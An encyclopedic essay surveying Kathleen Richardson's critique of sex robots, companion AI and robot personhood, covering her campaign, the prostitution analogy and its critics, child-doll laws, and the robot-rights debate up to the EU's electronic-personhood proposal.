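# Kathleen Richardson's critique of sex robots, companion AI and robot personhood

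## Richardson's research on robots and the Campaign Against Sex Robots

Kathleen Richardson is a British anthropologist and Professor of Ethics and Culture of Robots and AI at De Montfort University in Leicester. She has studied the people who build humanlike machines since the early 2000s, and since 2015 she has campaigned against sex robots, which are human-shaped dolls with motors, sensors or speech software, made for sexual use. She also objects to any machine designed to stand in for a partner, friend or carer, including the chatbots and robots that companies now sell as companion AI, and just as firmly to proposals to give robots rights. In her view, all of these rest on the same error of confusing persons with things. Many of her critics also work on the ethics of technology, and they dispute both her account of the problem and her solution.

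### Fieldwork at MIT

Richardson studied anthropology and linguistics at University College London, then completed a doctorate in social anthropology at Cambridge in 2008, according to De Montfort University's *Professor Kathleen Richardson*. For her fieldwork, she went to the robotics laboratories of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2003 to watch roboticists at work.

In the introduction to her latest book, *Sex Robots*, Richardson (2025) recalls a left-wing adolescence in which she watched Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* several times for its downtrodden workers, and believed that robots would take over menial tasks and leave people free to become poets, painters and scientists. She therefore arrived assuming that the humanlike machines MIT researchers were making were meant to lighten work. The researchers instead wanted robots that would be "socially interactive" and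 serve as companions, a discovery that, she writes, "shocks me now as much as then".

The laboratories' most famous product was Kismet, a cute-looking machine known as one of the first sociable robots. DARPA, the US military's research agency, partly funded it, and Richardson takes this as a sign that robotics and militarism are closely connected. But DARPA funded a great deal of American computer science, so its support is weak evidence about what Kismet was for.

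At MIT, people talked about robots as companions, friends and therapists. Richardson (2018) explains in *Challenging Sociality*, her book on robots and autism, that she encountered the idea that robots could become girlfriends or wives only some years later. Her objection to companion machines therefore came first, and her objection to sex robots grew out of it.

### Annihilation anxiety

Richardson's fieldwork became the book *An Anthropology of Robots and AI* (2015), which follows the robot from the worker of the 1920s to the "social" machine of the 2000s. It starts with *R.U.R.*, the play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot". Čapek's robots are manufactured labourers, and the play ends with the extinction of humanity. Richardson reads them as a picture of what industrial production was doing to human workers, who were valued only for their labour.

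Eighty years later, Richardson reports, the MIT researchers instead imagined their social robots as children and encouraged adults to treat them as a parent or guardian would. They made the machines unthreatening and even cute for this purpose. The roboticists constantly consulted robot fiction while they built, but they also ran into physical and social limits that novelists can ignore, and both influenced the finished machines. Observation of this kind is good evidence that engineers were thinking about films and novels, but weaker evidence that any particular robot would have turned out differently without them.

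Richardson uses the term "annihilation anxiety" for the fear of human destruction that arises when people erase the difference between humans and machines. She argues that this fear comes from a way of thinking that puts humans and non-humans on the same level and allows humans no distinctive quality. Her argument reverses an explanation she attributes to the French sociologist Bruno Latour, that people fear machines because they have placed humans above everything else. She found that roboticists and computer scientists often regarded a human being as a very complex machine. If they are right, a good enough machine could in principle take a person's place, and the old theme of extinction keeps returning because people sense this. On this account, social life disappears first, not the human body.

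Richardson bases much of her argument on one scene from the laboratory. When a robot made a mistake or got stuck, a roboticist stepped in to deal with the problem, which looked like an adult helping a child. Richardson sees this as a preview of life with such machines, in which people will have to become simpler, more scripted and less spontaneous to make a robot's social performance work. Her interpretation is suggestive, but engineers also step in to fix photocopiers, and her point depends on how limited the robots of 2003 were. Chatbots built on large language models can handle ordinary unscripted speech, so their users have to adapt less. To meet these objections, the worry would have to be about what people come to expect of one another rather than how they talk to the machine.

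### Four terms

Anthropomorphism is the habit of giving human form or traits to something that is not human. A driver who swears at a car that will not start is anthropomorphising it, without believing that the car can hear. Richardson wanted a word for something stronger. In *Technological Animism*, a chapter in a collection on animism (the belief that animals, objects or places have souls), she grouped roboticists with Siberian herders and Amazonian peoples. Technological animism means treating machines as alive or as persons in the belief that technology can make them so. For example, an engineer might expect the next version of a robot to be a person.

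"Property relations" is Richardson's broadest term. In *The Politics of Love*, on her website, she applies it to every economic, political, ethical and cultural system in which people and things are interchangeable. Slavery is the clearest case, since the owner can buy and sell a human being. She also includes prostitution and robots sold as girlfriends, because with these robots the substitution is reversed and an owned thing takes a person's place. The definition is so broad that its limits are unclear. Whether it covers an ordinary job, for example, depends on how strictly one interprets "interchangeable", and much of the later argument depends on such cases.

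Abolitionist feminism is the view that prostitution and pornography are exploitation and should be ended rather than regulated as work. Its supporters deliberately took the name from the movement against slavery. Feminists who disagree use the term "sex work" and want labour protections for those who do it.

### What is on sale in late 2026

Richardson concedes in the 2025 book that there were "hardly any" sex robots on the market when she wrote it. (She puts "sex" in inverted commas because, in her view, no artefact can take part in it.) She defends writing about them by arguing that it would be too late to respond once they were established, and she looks to sex dolls for evidence of what is coming. The American company RealDoll has sold lifelike ones since the mid-1990s.

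A year later the concession still mostly holds. RealDoll's newest product, a $6,999 male doll called Logan, cannot talk, vibrate or connect to anything (SEXTECHGUIDE, *RealDoll's Logan*, 2026). The company's next robots, at around $22,000, will share one AI memory with an app and handheld toys, and will refuse sex until the owner has learned about consent, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries* (2026). Movement is less advanced than conversation. Another manufacturer, Evas Doll, offers motorised legs that respond to voice commands, but only on two models and only while plugged in (SEXTECHGUIDE, *Evas Doll Gives Its Sex Dolls Voice-Controlled Robot Legs*, 2026). Somnia Lab is paying motion-capture actors to teach its Model L more than a hundred positions, but the basic version, due in 2027, will come with only four and will not walk. SEXTECHGUIDE's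 *Somnia Lab Sex Robot Model L* (2026) also found that the pre-order button did not work.

Buyers have shown more interest in machines that their makers do not describe as sexual. In June 2026 the Chinese robot maker UBTech launched the U1 series, humanoids designed only for companionship. 三伏 (2026), in *第一批性爱机器人，满足了谁？* ("The first sex robots: whom did they satisfy?"), reports 13,361 orders before the launch, ten times the company's orders for full-size humanoids in all of the previous year. Prices run from 119,800 yuan for a half-body to 990,000 yuan for the most mobile male version. The machines on stage moved jerkily and fell well short of the promotional film, and a battery charge lasts two to four hours. The article also reports that a Chinese start-up that openly makes sex robots had just closed its third round of funding.

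The line between the two kinds of product is partly a matter of marketing. *Rebranding Sex Robots* (Masterson and Robert, 2025) analysed 86 interviews, press releases and web pages from Realbotix, a company that grew out of RealDoll and its talking sex robot Harmony. After a merger in 2024, Realbotix began to present its robots as social ones, suited to museums, nursing homes and theme parks. Its full-body model cost $175,000 and could move its arms and face but could not stand unaided. The chief executive spoke of a loneliness epidemic and acknowledged in some interviews that the robots could be boyfriends or girlfriends. *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000* (Thompson, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was taking pre-orders for armless tabletop versions at under $12,000. The legal scholar Carlotta Rigotti, interviewed in *Why smart sex robots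 are far from harmless* (Bongers, 2025), says that vague labels such as "companion robot" are one reason nobody has reliable figures for the industry. This evidence fits Richardson's wider thesis better than her narrower one, because sex robots remain rare while the substitute companion that startled her at MIT has found customers.

### The campaign

Richardson launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots in September 2015 with Erik Billing, a robotics researcher at the University of Skövde in Sweden. Her position paper of the same year set out the campaign's reasoning, comparing sex robots with prostitution. The BBC had reported the story by 15 September, with a headline about a call for a ban, and Siegel (2015) relayed that call to roboticists in *Call for a ban on robots designed as sex toys*.

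On its website, the campaign objected that the development of sex robots "further sexually objectifies women" and would reduce an empathy that people can develop only in mutual relationships. Other statements of its aims were milder, and asked computer scientists to examine their consciences before contributing code, hardware or ideas. The legal philosopher John Danaher, who quoted both kinds on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), complained that the campaign drew its publicity from the objections and could retreat to the milder statements. The campaign's founders told Broadly that they did not want a complete ban and hoped to start a debate. Yet Richardson had modelled it on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which does seek a prohibition. An open letter from AI researchers against autonomous weapons had also come out shortly before the campaign, which strengthened the association.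 Richardson's 2016 talk *Are Sex Robots as Bad as Killer Robots?* took its title from an Oxford academic who had signed that letter but declined to support a similar one about sex robots.

The campaign quickly attracted publicity. De Montfort University's *The Ethics of Sex Robots and Harms to Women and Girls* lists Newsnight, Fox News, Channel 4 News and Netflix among the outlets that featured Richardson. The same autumn, the Malaysian authorities cancelled the second International Congress on Love and Sex with Robots, which David Levy, the best-known advocate of such relationships, had planned to hold there in November. Danaher called this the campaign's possible first "scalp" but added that a direct causal link was hard to claim. No evidence has turned up that the Malaysian officials acted because of the campaign, and the timing may be a coincidence.

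The campaign's later influence is easier to trace, though the account comes from De Montfort's submission to a national research assessment, which universities write to show impact. In Houston, a group called Elijah Rising used Richardson's arguments in a petition against a planned "sex doll brothel", gathered over 13,000 supporters and stopped the business. A US congressman, Daniel Donovan, asked Richardson for written evidence in support of the CREEPER Act of 2017, a bill against child sex dolls that passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate. Feminist organisations in Britain, France, Australia and the United States added sex robots to their agendas.

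### *Man-Made Women*

In July 2020, during the Covid lockdowns, the campaign held an online workshop with speakers from ten feminist organisations and more than 200 participants. A reading group of academics, journalists and activists grew out of the workshop. It met on Saturdays across several time zones and called itself the Feminist Academy of Technology and Ethics (FATES). The group's discussions led to the book *Man-Made Women* (2022), edited by Richardson and Charlotta Odlind, who managed the group's campaigns. Its nine chapters cover topics including the Pygmalion myth, doll brothels, fetishism and child dolls.

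The editors open with Sergi Santos, the Spanish engineer behind a robot called Samantha, who tells a film crew that "if you touch her here, she will feel", a clear case of technological animism. They treat sex dolls as the direct ancestors of the robots. They argue that both are pornographic representations of women, with a choice of breast size, ethnicity and categories such as "teenage", and that only a society that already treats women as objects could have produced them. In their view, adult and child versions work by the same mechanisms of degradation, so it makes no sense to condemn one and tolerate the other. They also argue that ethicists who discuss robots as a cure for loneliness or an aid to therapy help make the products respectable by leaving out this origin.

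Even if most of that history is right, it does not show how the dolls affect the people who own them. The editors argue from marketing, imagery and the academic literature rather than from studies of owners. They also overstate how much that literature favours sex robots. Danaher, whom they list among the defenders, had written in 2015 that he leaned towards permitting most sex robots but might favour strict limits on some, and that a ban on child-shaped ones was plausible. The charge that ethicists have paid little attention to women is harder to dismiss, because the supposed beneficiaries in the works the editors cite are often men, including husbands, prisoners, soldiers and monks.

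The discussions also led the campaign to rename itself the Campaign Against Porn Robots in 2021, though its web address still contains the old name. Members reasoned that sex happens between human beings, so the term "sex robot" wrongly implies that using one is sex. Rigotti's impression in 2025 was that the campaign had moved from demanding a ban towards opening the subject for discussion, which fits what its founders told Broadly ten years earlier better than it fits the headlines. FATES has widened its remit to deepfakes, hologram girlfriends and surrogacy. Richardson's website now describes her subject as "technologies developed as relational substitutes", which would also have covered the robots she found at MIT.

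## The argument that sex robots copy prostitution, and the calls for a ban

The campaign's position paper takes its central comparison, between sex robots and prostitution, from its opponent David Levy. In 2007, Levy argued that people would want sex with robots for the same reasons they pay prostitutes. Richardson accepted the comparison and treated it as a reason to oppose the robots.

### What Levy proposed

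Levy (2007), in *Love and Sex with Robots*, predicted that people would befriend, desire and eventually marry robots. He had mainly in mind people who cannot form satisfying relationships with others. He told Choi in an interview, *Humans Marrying Robots?*, that he had dedicated *Love and Sex with Robots* to "Anthony", a student who had tried having girlfriends but preferred computers, and to everyone like him.

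While reading about sex dolls, Levy decided that sex with a doll resembled sex with a prostitute, who does not love the customer either. He told Choi that prostitution was "a very good analogy", so he looked at studies of why people pay for sex and found four common reasons. Many clients want to feel that the prostitute likes them, which the researcher Elizabeth Plumridge called the "myth of mutuality". Others want variety, want sex without obligations, or have no success in finding a partner. Levy argued that a robot could satisfy all four kinds of client. He thought it might even sustain the myth better than a person could, because a client is reminded of the money at every visit, while a robot's owner pays once and soon forgets. He expected women to be as keen as men, though his evidence about female clients was thin and came largely from ten magazine interviews and a television documentary.

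Danaher set out the reasoning behind Levy's prediction in a 2013 post for IEET, a technology ethics institute. People have sex for pleasure and closeness, and a robot might offer both, but that does not explain why anyone would choose a robot over a person. The motives of people who pay for sex are meant to explain that choice. Danaher found the prediction plausible, but he was less impressed by Levy's ethical argument that using a sex robot is as harmless as using a vibrator. The comparison works for a lifeless machine but would fail if robots ever showed the outward signs of being persons. The technology also developed more slowly than Levy had predicted. By 2019 he readily admitted that he had been too optimistic, according to the host of the HRI Podcast.

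Some of Levy's evidence supports Richardson's case better than his own. Plumridge interviewed clients of a New Zealand massage parlour and concluded that they knew little about who the women really were and imagined them having feelings that served the clients' own pleasure. Levy found this encouraging, since customers who can imagine affection in a stranger can probably imagine it in a machine. Richardson sees the same habit as the main thing wrong with buying sex.

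### The 2015 position paper

In *The Asymmetrical 'Relationship'*, Richardson starts by denying that prostitution is a service like any other. She cites a report for the European Parliament that put the number of people in prostitution worldwide at 40 to 42 million, with 90% of them dependent on a procurer and three-quarters aged between 13 and 25.

Richardson next argues that when a man buys sex, only he counts as a subject, someone whose thoughts and feelings matter, and the seller becomes a thing. Her evidence comes from interviews with men who pay for sex. One compared it to "renting a girlfriend or wife" from a catalogue. The researchers noticed that the men often acknowledged a woman's situation and then attributed to her whatever feelings they wanted her to have.

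Richardson then turns to empathy, which she defines, following the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, as the ability to recognise and respond to another person's thoughts and feelings. She argues that buying sex lets a man switch this ability off. A programmable machine with no wishes of its own fits the seller's role perfectly, so it seems logical to her that Levy chose prostitution as his model. She concludes that robots built on that model will reinforce relationships in which only one side counts as human.

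The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had argued that robots are appliances and that people may do with them as they wish. Richardson agrees that robots are not human but denies that this makes them harmless. People build their ideas about gender, race and class into the things they make, and she asks which ideas go into a sex robot. Her example is Roxxxy, a robot from the American company TrueCompanion. She describes Roxxxy as a male view of an attractive woman with three points of entry.

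The step about empathy is the weakest. Another of the men Richardson quotes said, "I feel sorry for these girls but this is what I want". He noticed the women's distress and went ahead anyway, which may be morally worse than not noticing. But it suggests that he still had empathy after paying for sex, and the argument about robots depends on empathy wearing away. The two cases also differ because a man who uses a robot is not ignoring anybody's feelings. Any harm to real women must therefore be indirect, either through how he later treats them or through the picture of women that the product spreads. The paper suggests both possibilities but does not develop them.

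As Richardson points out, Levy drew the parallel between sex robots and prostitution before she did. His chapter on paying for sex promises to discuss "the parallels between paying human prostitutes and purchasing robot sex". (Richardson misquotes the ending as "purchasing sex robots", which loses his point that people might also rent a robot by the hour.) But Levy was comparing customers' motives. For Richardson's argument to work, the moral faults of prostitution must also apply to sex robots, and nothing in Levy's book establishes that.

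### Three objections to the argument

The most detailed reply comes from Danaher, Earp and Sandberg, in *Should we campaign against sex robots?*, who reconstruct the position paper in four steps:

1. Relations between prostitutes and clients are ethically problematic, particularly because clients objectify prostitutes.
2. Developers are modelling relations between humans and sex robots on prostitution, so the two will share similar properties.
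3. Relations between humans and sex robots will therefore be ethically problematic.
4. People therefore ought to campaign against sex robots.

Their first objection is that the campaign's aims are too unclear to support the last step. In a single 2015 article, *The Irish Times* reported both that Richardson wanted a ban and that she only wanted people to examine what making these robots means. Danaher had already complained about the unclear aims on his blog. In the chapter, they argue that the difference matters because a total ban on a product for private use needs far more justification than a request that manufacturers consider ethical issues, which needs little. They think a liberal state should normally presume against banning such products.

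The second objection is that Richardson gives a selective picture of sex work. Danaher and colleagues cite research by the sociologist Teela Sanders and others, who found that only a minority of clients are violent and that regular clients and sex workers often respect each other. They add that unpaid relationships can lack respect too, and that customers also ignore the feelings of massage therapists and carpenters, yet nobody proposes to abolish those trades. They concede that there are moral differences between these cases, but argue that a ban can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Prohibition might help someone who is being forced to sell sex by a trafficker, but a poor person who sees selling sex as the least bad way to earn money would lose that option and still be poor.

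Hancock writes in *Should society accept sex robots?* (2020) that she once worked with the campaign and accepted its comparison while she was studying people who sold sex outdoors. She still thinks that the clients of those who do so to survive lack empathy, but she changed her mind about the comparison when she began to study indoor workers, whose experiences were very different. Much of the dispute is therefore about which part of the trade is typical. Richardson relies on evidence of coercion, while Hancock restricts her article to the online industry and takes many of her examples from people confident enough to campaign or appear on television. Neither set of evidence can support a claim about prostitution as a whole.

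Hancock also finds any comparison of sex workers with robots demeaning. She argues that escorts and webcam performers also sell conversation, advice and companionship, and that the comparison reduces them to their bodies. This objection applies only partly to Richardson, who accuses buyers of treating sellers as things but does not believe that sellers are things. It is a bigger problem for Levy, since a robot that replaced a skilled escort would need the escort's social abilities. Hancock thought in 2020 that AI was nowhere near having them. Chatbots have since become much better at conversation and advice, which weakens that part of her case.

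The third objection is that the comparison does not work well when applied to robots. A sex worker is a person and a robot is not, which has consequences for both sides. Nobody can wrong the robot, but a ban would not harm it either, as a ban on prostitution might harm sex workers. Danaher and colleagues conclude that Richardson's real concern must be other people, and they rewrite the second step to say that sex robots will encourage users to treat humans with less empathy and so deepen existing inequalities. They then give four reasons for doubt:

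- Developers do not have to follow Levy. TrueCompanion advertised a setting called "Frigid Farah", in which Roxxxy would show reluctance, and a regulator could forbid such settings or require every robot to give clear signs of consent.
- Studies of pornography and sexual violence conflict with one another, and nobody knows whether robots would encourage aggression or satisfy it.
- Sex robots might have benefits, for example for some disabled people or for couples with different levels of desire.
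- Regulation has costs. After Canada's Supreme Court set a new test for obscenity, mainstream pornography flourished while material for sexual minorities was suppressed.

The first step of the argument holds for coerced prostitution but is disputed for prostitution as a whole. The second describes Levy's book fairly, but one book is poor evidence about an industry. The third is a reasonable worry that nobody has confirmed. The fourth does not follow if the campaign wants a ban, though it might if it wants only a debate.

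However, the chapter is too quick to assume that anyone who objects to sex robots in themselves, rather than to their effects, must hold a conservative view of sex. Danaher's *Building better sex robots* describes two arguments that don't require such a view. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued that pornography is itself a way of subordinating women, as well as a cause of harm to them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow similarly argued that robots that simulate refusing sex express disrespect for women, whatever their users go on to do. Richardson could argue along these lines without evidence about behaviour, but she would have to show that ordinary sex robots express contempt, not only those built for rape fantasies.

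### Better robots instead of a ban

Kate Devlin, a computer scientist, replied to the campaign within days of the first headlines in *In defence of sex machines* (Devlin, 2015). She shared Richardson's misgivings about gender and agreed that a discussion was overdue. But she thought a ban would end the discussion before it had started, and warned against bringing "established prudishness" into a new technology. She argued that because a machine is a blank slate, designers need not copy the male fantasy, or even make a sex robot male or female.

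Danaher later turned this idea into a programme, using feminist pornography as his model. Some feminists responded to degrading pornography by making their own, and Danaher identifies three ways they tried to improve it. They changed the content, for example by showing women of all ages and types, and the process, by letting performers help decide what they would do and with whom. They also paid attention to the context in which people watch. He recommends the same approach for robots, with more varied bodies and scripts, more women in the companies that make them and a more thoughtful public conversation. He admits that feminist pornography has remained a niche and that the mainstream has not reformed, but he hopes robots will be different because the debate has started before the industry is established.

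RealDoll's plan for robots that refuse sex until the owner has learned about consent is a small step in this direction. It would not satisfy Richardson, because the owner has still bought the robot, and the company designed the refusal and can remove it.

Jan Peter Bergen takes the worry about empathy more seriously than most of the campaign's critics do. Bergen (2020), in *Love(rs) in the making*, reads it as an argument from moral degradation, which holds that sex robots are dangerous because of what they do to their users as moral and sexual beings. Bergen draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who connected responsibility with encountering another person's otherness, the part of them that one cannot absorb or control. Levinas also described a kind of erotic enjoyment that is compatible with responsibility, and Bergen argues that current sex robots invite a different kind. Future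 designs could come closer to what Levinas described and so relieve some of the campaign's concerns. Bergen's reading explains how using a robot could make someone a worse partner, which the position paper does not. Whether users change in this way still needs research.

### Would sex robots reduce prostitution?

The substitution claim is that sex robots or dolls would reduce prostitution or abuse by offering a replacement. Levy applies it to prostitution, and expects "a cold wind" to blow through the profession once robots are plentiful. The campaign, by contrast, said in a statement on its website, quoted in Inverse's *The New Movement to Ban Sex Robots*, that technology and the sex trade reinforce each other and create "more demand for human bodies".

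Richardson argues that existing substitutes for paid sex have not reduced demand for it. Dolls and vibrators were on sale in the 1990s, yet the share of men who reported ever having paid for sex rose from 5.6% in 1990 to 8.8% in 2000. Levy cites almost the same figures for Britain, with the second rounded to "more than 9 percent", but predicts that robots will end the trend.

The figures cannot settle the matter, partly because they record only what men admit. If 10% of men had paid for sex in both years, and 56% of them admitted it in 1990 and 88% in 2000, the survey would show a rise from 5.6% to 8.8% with no change in behaviour. Levy himself reports that researchers who found a similar increase in Britain wondered whether men had just become more willing to admit it. He also describes an American study in which men reported almost four times as much contact with prostitutes when answering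 on a computer as when answering an interviewer or on paper.

Even if the rise was real, many other things changed in that decade. The internet spread, for example, and Richardson herself blames it for the growth of the sex trade. The rise might have been larger without dolls. RealDoll started selling only in the middle of the decade, and few men can have owned one of its dolls by the end of the decade. Answers to a question about a man's whole life also change slowly, because a man who paid for sex in 1970 still counts in 2000 even if he has since bought a doll and stopped.

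The substitution claim is no better supported. Many of the clients in Levy's sources wanted warmth from a person, and a robot might not satisfy them. Writing for IEET, Danaher suggested that automation of other work could even push more people into selling sex. On the other side, Hancock notes that nobody has shown that trafficking rises where doll brothels open. Neither Levy nor the campaign can say much about the effect on prostitution until someone follows buyers of sex before and after they acquire a doll or robot, and compares them with similar men who do not.

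### Child sex dolls

The substitution claim is most controversial when it concerns children. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that childlike robots might help to treat paedophilia, and Devlin wrote that sex robots could be a valid way to extend virtual-reality therapy for sex offenders, subject to ethical considerations. The hope is that a doll or robot would provide a safe outlet. Richardson mentions Arkin's proposal only briefly in 2015, as a sign of where the market was heading, but her wider argument still applies. She thinks that buying sex teaches people to consider only the buyer's needs, and that children suffer as a result. The campaign's early website, quoted by Philosophical Disquisitions, rejected the view that "adult and child sex robots" would benefit society, and Richardson later supported the American bill against child sex dolls.

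There is little evidence on whether the dolls prevent or encourage abuse. Rick Brown and Jane Shelling, who reviewed the subject for the Australian Institute of Criminology in 2019, found no evidence that the dolls help to prevent it. They also warned that dolls might lead some users to offend against children, but they inferred this risk rather than measured it. An experiment that gave such dolls to men at risk of offending would be very hard to justify, so there may never be firm evidence.

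Several countries have restricted childlike sex dolls. In Britain, a judge ruled in 2017 that a childlike doll was obscene, which allowed prosecutors to use a Victorian customs law against people who imported such dolls. Australia made possession a federal crime in 2019, with a maximum sentence of 15 years, and Germany outlawed sale and possession in 2021.

Such laws do not have to depend on a prediction about behaviour. Danaher, who is lenient about most sex robots, has defended an argument like Sparrow's against childlike ones and those designed for rape fantasies. On this view, it is wrong to make or enjoy a representation of child abuse even if no child is harmed. This reasoning is harder to apply to dolls that look like adults. Adults, unlike children, can consent to sex, so the act such a doll represents need not be wrong. *Man-Made Women*, whose editors see no sense in condemning one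 kind of doll and tolerating the other, therefore needs a separate argument about how adult dolls portray women.

### The comparison with killer robots

Richardson modelled the Campaign Against Sex Robots on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants an international ban on fully autonomous weapons before armies deploy them. These weapons can choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Campaign Against Sex Robots has never made such a specific demand, and it did not publish the terms of a law.

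Danaher and colleagues argue that none of the main arguments against autonomous weapons applies to sex robots. Critics of the weapons fear that a machine will mistake a civilian for a soldier, whereas ordinary safety standards can deal with a malfunctioning sex robot. Critics also say that someone must be morally responsible for every killing in war, and that a machine cannot be. A sex robot does not need to be morally responsible, and one that was would create a new problem, because its owner would need its consent. Most importantly, autonomous weapons exist to kill people, so stopping them directly prevents serious harm. Any harm from sex robots would depend on what their users later chose to do, and there may be better ways to influence those choices. Sandberg, who signed the open letter against autonomous weapons, therefore considers a campaign against sex robots a waste of effort.

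The contrast is less complete than the chapter implies. Governments do restrict products, such as guns, because of what people may later do with them. But they usually have evidence that the product makes the harm more likely or more severe, and that evidence is missing for sex robots. A ban on sex robots would also be harder to write than a weapons treaty, which can refer to the decision to kill. The ban would have to distinguish sex robots from companion robots with similar bodies and software, and Realbotix has already switched its products from one description to the other.

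## The case against rights and legal personhood for robots

In *Sex Robot Matters* (Richardson, 2017), Richardson argues that giving a robot rights and treating a woman as a thing come from the same mistake, though they might seem to be opposites. The paper opens with the almost 21 million people whom the United Nations then estimated to be victims of slavery, and then turns to scholars who want protections for machines. Some of them want robot rights, meaning moral or legal protections owed to a robot for its own sake. Others want protections for different reasons, and Richardson does not always separate the two groups.

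### Aristotle's living tool

In the *Politics*, Aristotle defended slavery by classing slaves as property and tools. In sailing, he counted both the helmsman's rudder and his lookout as tools, one lifeless and the other living. He added that if a loom could weave by itself, masters would not need slaves. Writers on robotics often cite this passage as an early vision of automation.

Richardson thinks Aristotle was wrong to regard slaves as tools of any kind. Unlike tools, slaves resisted the people who used them, most famously in the revolt that Spartacus led against Rome, and their owners had to control them by force. Aristotle himself mentions people with a similar view, who said that only convention separated slave from free and that slavery rested on force.

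Resistance alone would not have changed Aristotle's mind. Horses resist their riders too, and he accepted that slaves were human beings with wills. He denied that they could deliberate. Spartacus is better evidence against that claim, because leading an army of escaped slaves for two years required planning. No one in the debate about robots defends Aristotle's view of slaves. They disagree about the argument Richardson bases on her reply to him.

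Richardson then argues that once a society accepts that a person can be a thing, people can also imagine that a thing is a person. She says that Aristotle's view of persons as property is "driving robotics today" and allows researchers to argue for robot rights, not that robots are the new slaves. Her main evidence is that advocates of sex robots took prostitution as their model.

Richardson bases the last step of her argument on Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which describes all human beings as born free and equal, endowed with reason and conscience, and obliged to treat one another "in a spirit of brotherhood". She takes this to mean that people have rights because of something intrinsic to each of them and because they give rights to one another through their relationships. She thinks neither applies to machines, so extending rights to them could weaken the idea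 of what a human is and "begin to redefine the human as an object". She also suspects a commercial motive, because human rights law prevents a market in which everything is for sale, including organs and the sexual exploitation of children. People who want such a market would benefit from a weaker idea of the human.

### What Gunkel, Darling and Bryson propose

Richardson criticises three scholars who disagree with one another. David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology at Northern Illinois University, is closest to the position she attacks. In a passage she quotes, he writes that the question of machine rights is about more than admitting "one more historically excluded other" and requires people to rethink from the beginning who deserves moral consideration. Law and morality sort everything into persons and things, and Gunkel argues in *Persons or Things* (2024) that this rethinking is needed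 because socially interactive robots fit neither category well.

Gunkel questions the division that Richardson wants to defend, rather than simply declaring robots to be persons. Both start from the same history, in which societies denied full human status to women and people of colour. Gunkel takes it as a reason to question where people now draw the boundary of moral concern. Richardson sees human rights as the remedy for those exclusions, so she thinks weakening the category of the human would be a step backwards. The history cannot settle whether robots belong inside the boundary, because some exclusions, such as that of toasters, are justified.

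Kate Darling, a robot ethicist, is more concerned with how people behave. According to Richardson, Darling sees protecting humanlike robots as a way to promote human empathy. A review in *The Times* of a later book by Darling said she wanted people to view robots "like domestic animals". Kant gave a similar reason for kindness to animals, arguing that cruelty to them makes people harder towards one another. On this reasoning, nobody owes the robot anything, so a law protecting it would not give it rights in the strict sense.

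Richardson's objection to sex robots relies on much the same premise as Darling's proposal, that how people treat humanlike machines affects how they treat each other. That premise gives her a reason to support rules against abusing such machines, and she cannot reject it without giving up her warning about empathy. She could answer that it would be better not to build the machines, but that would not help with the ones already in people's homes.

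Joanna Bryson regards robots as appliances and denies them any rights. In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bryson, 2020), she argues that AI is always a product of design, even when a system learns from data. People choose the learning method and the data, and decide when the system is ready for release. They can keep records of these decisions, and courts can hold them to account. She writes that no fact of biology or computer science marks a point where human responsibility has to end. In her view, writers often complicate the definition of intelligence with ideas such as sentience to "evade regulation or responsibility".

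In *Sex Robot Matters*, Richardson objects to the language of Bryson's 2010 chapter, *Robots Should Be Slaves*. She argues that calling an appliance a slave repeats Aristotle's assumption that a slave is a kind of appliance. That is a fair criticism of the word, but Bryson's argument works equally well with "tool" or "product", as her 2020 chapter demonstrates. Richardson's claim that Aristotle's view drives robotics is hard to maintain if Bryson's argument, one of her main examples, reaches the same conclusion without the word "slave".

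### Two chapters in one handbook

Gunkel and Richardson both contributed to *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, edited by Dubber, Pasquale and Das (2020). In his chapter, Gunkel (2020) describes the usual way of deciding whether a machine has moral standing, which he calls the properties approach. A philosopher picks a morally relevant property, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer, and asks whether the machine has it. Gunkel thinks this method has serious difficulties because people disagree about which property counts and what a word like "consciousness" means, and nobody can inspect another being's experience directly. He proposes starting from relationships instead, by looking at how people respond to a machine when they meet it.

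Richardson's chapter, "The Complexity of Otherness", takes an anthropological approach. According to the handbook's index, it moves from the idea of intelligence, through sex robots and *The Stepford Wives*, to personhood. The entries under personhood include the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which made former slaves citizens, and several scholars who have studied the relation between persons and property. One is Margaret Jane Radin, a legal theorist who argued that some things are so closely tied to being a person that people should not trade them like ordinary goods. Radin's argument lets Richardson explain what is wrong with treating people as property without making any claim about the origins of robotics.

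The work of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern complicates Richardson's argument. *The Gender of the Gift*, her study of Melanesia, contrasts economies based on gifts with those based on commodities. In a commodity economy, both people and things take the social form of things, while in a gift economy both take the social form of persons. If she is right, people can treat objects as persons without first learning to treat persons as property. Richardson might reply that Melanesians were not selling objects as substitutes for wives. But then her objection would be to the sale and the substitution, and personifying objects would be harmless in itself.

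Relationships matter to both Gunkel and Richardson, but for Gunkel they can bring a robot into the moral community. Richardson has to rule this out, because otherwise an owner's devotion to a doll might give the doll moral standing. She argues in *Sex Robot Matters* that people can experience their humanity and mutuality only with another human. Her case against robot rights therefore cannot rest on relationships alone and also requires the first foundation, something intrinsic that humans have and machines lack.

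In a 2020 paper, Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk make a more modest case against the whole debate. They argue that AI ethics should concentrate on the people whom AI systems affect, and that the people who make and operate a system should answer for what it does. On this view, robot rights are a distraction, regardless of the idea's history. C4E Journal's *Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, a reading list that accompanies the handbook, includes the paper under Richardson's chapter.

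### Electronic personhood in the European Union

Robot personhood briefly became a practical question in the European Union. In January 2017, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee published a report that discussed "electronic personalities" for self-learning robots, according to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019). Parliament adopted a resolution on the subject the next month. Paragraph 59(f), which Nathalie Nevejans quotes in *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018), suggested creating a legal status "in the long run" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as electronic persons responsible for repairing any damage they caused. This was meant for cases in which a robot that learns and acts independently injures someone and it is hard to tell which human is liable.

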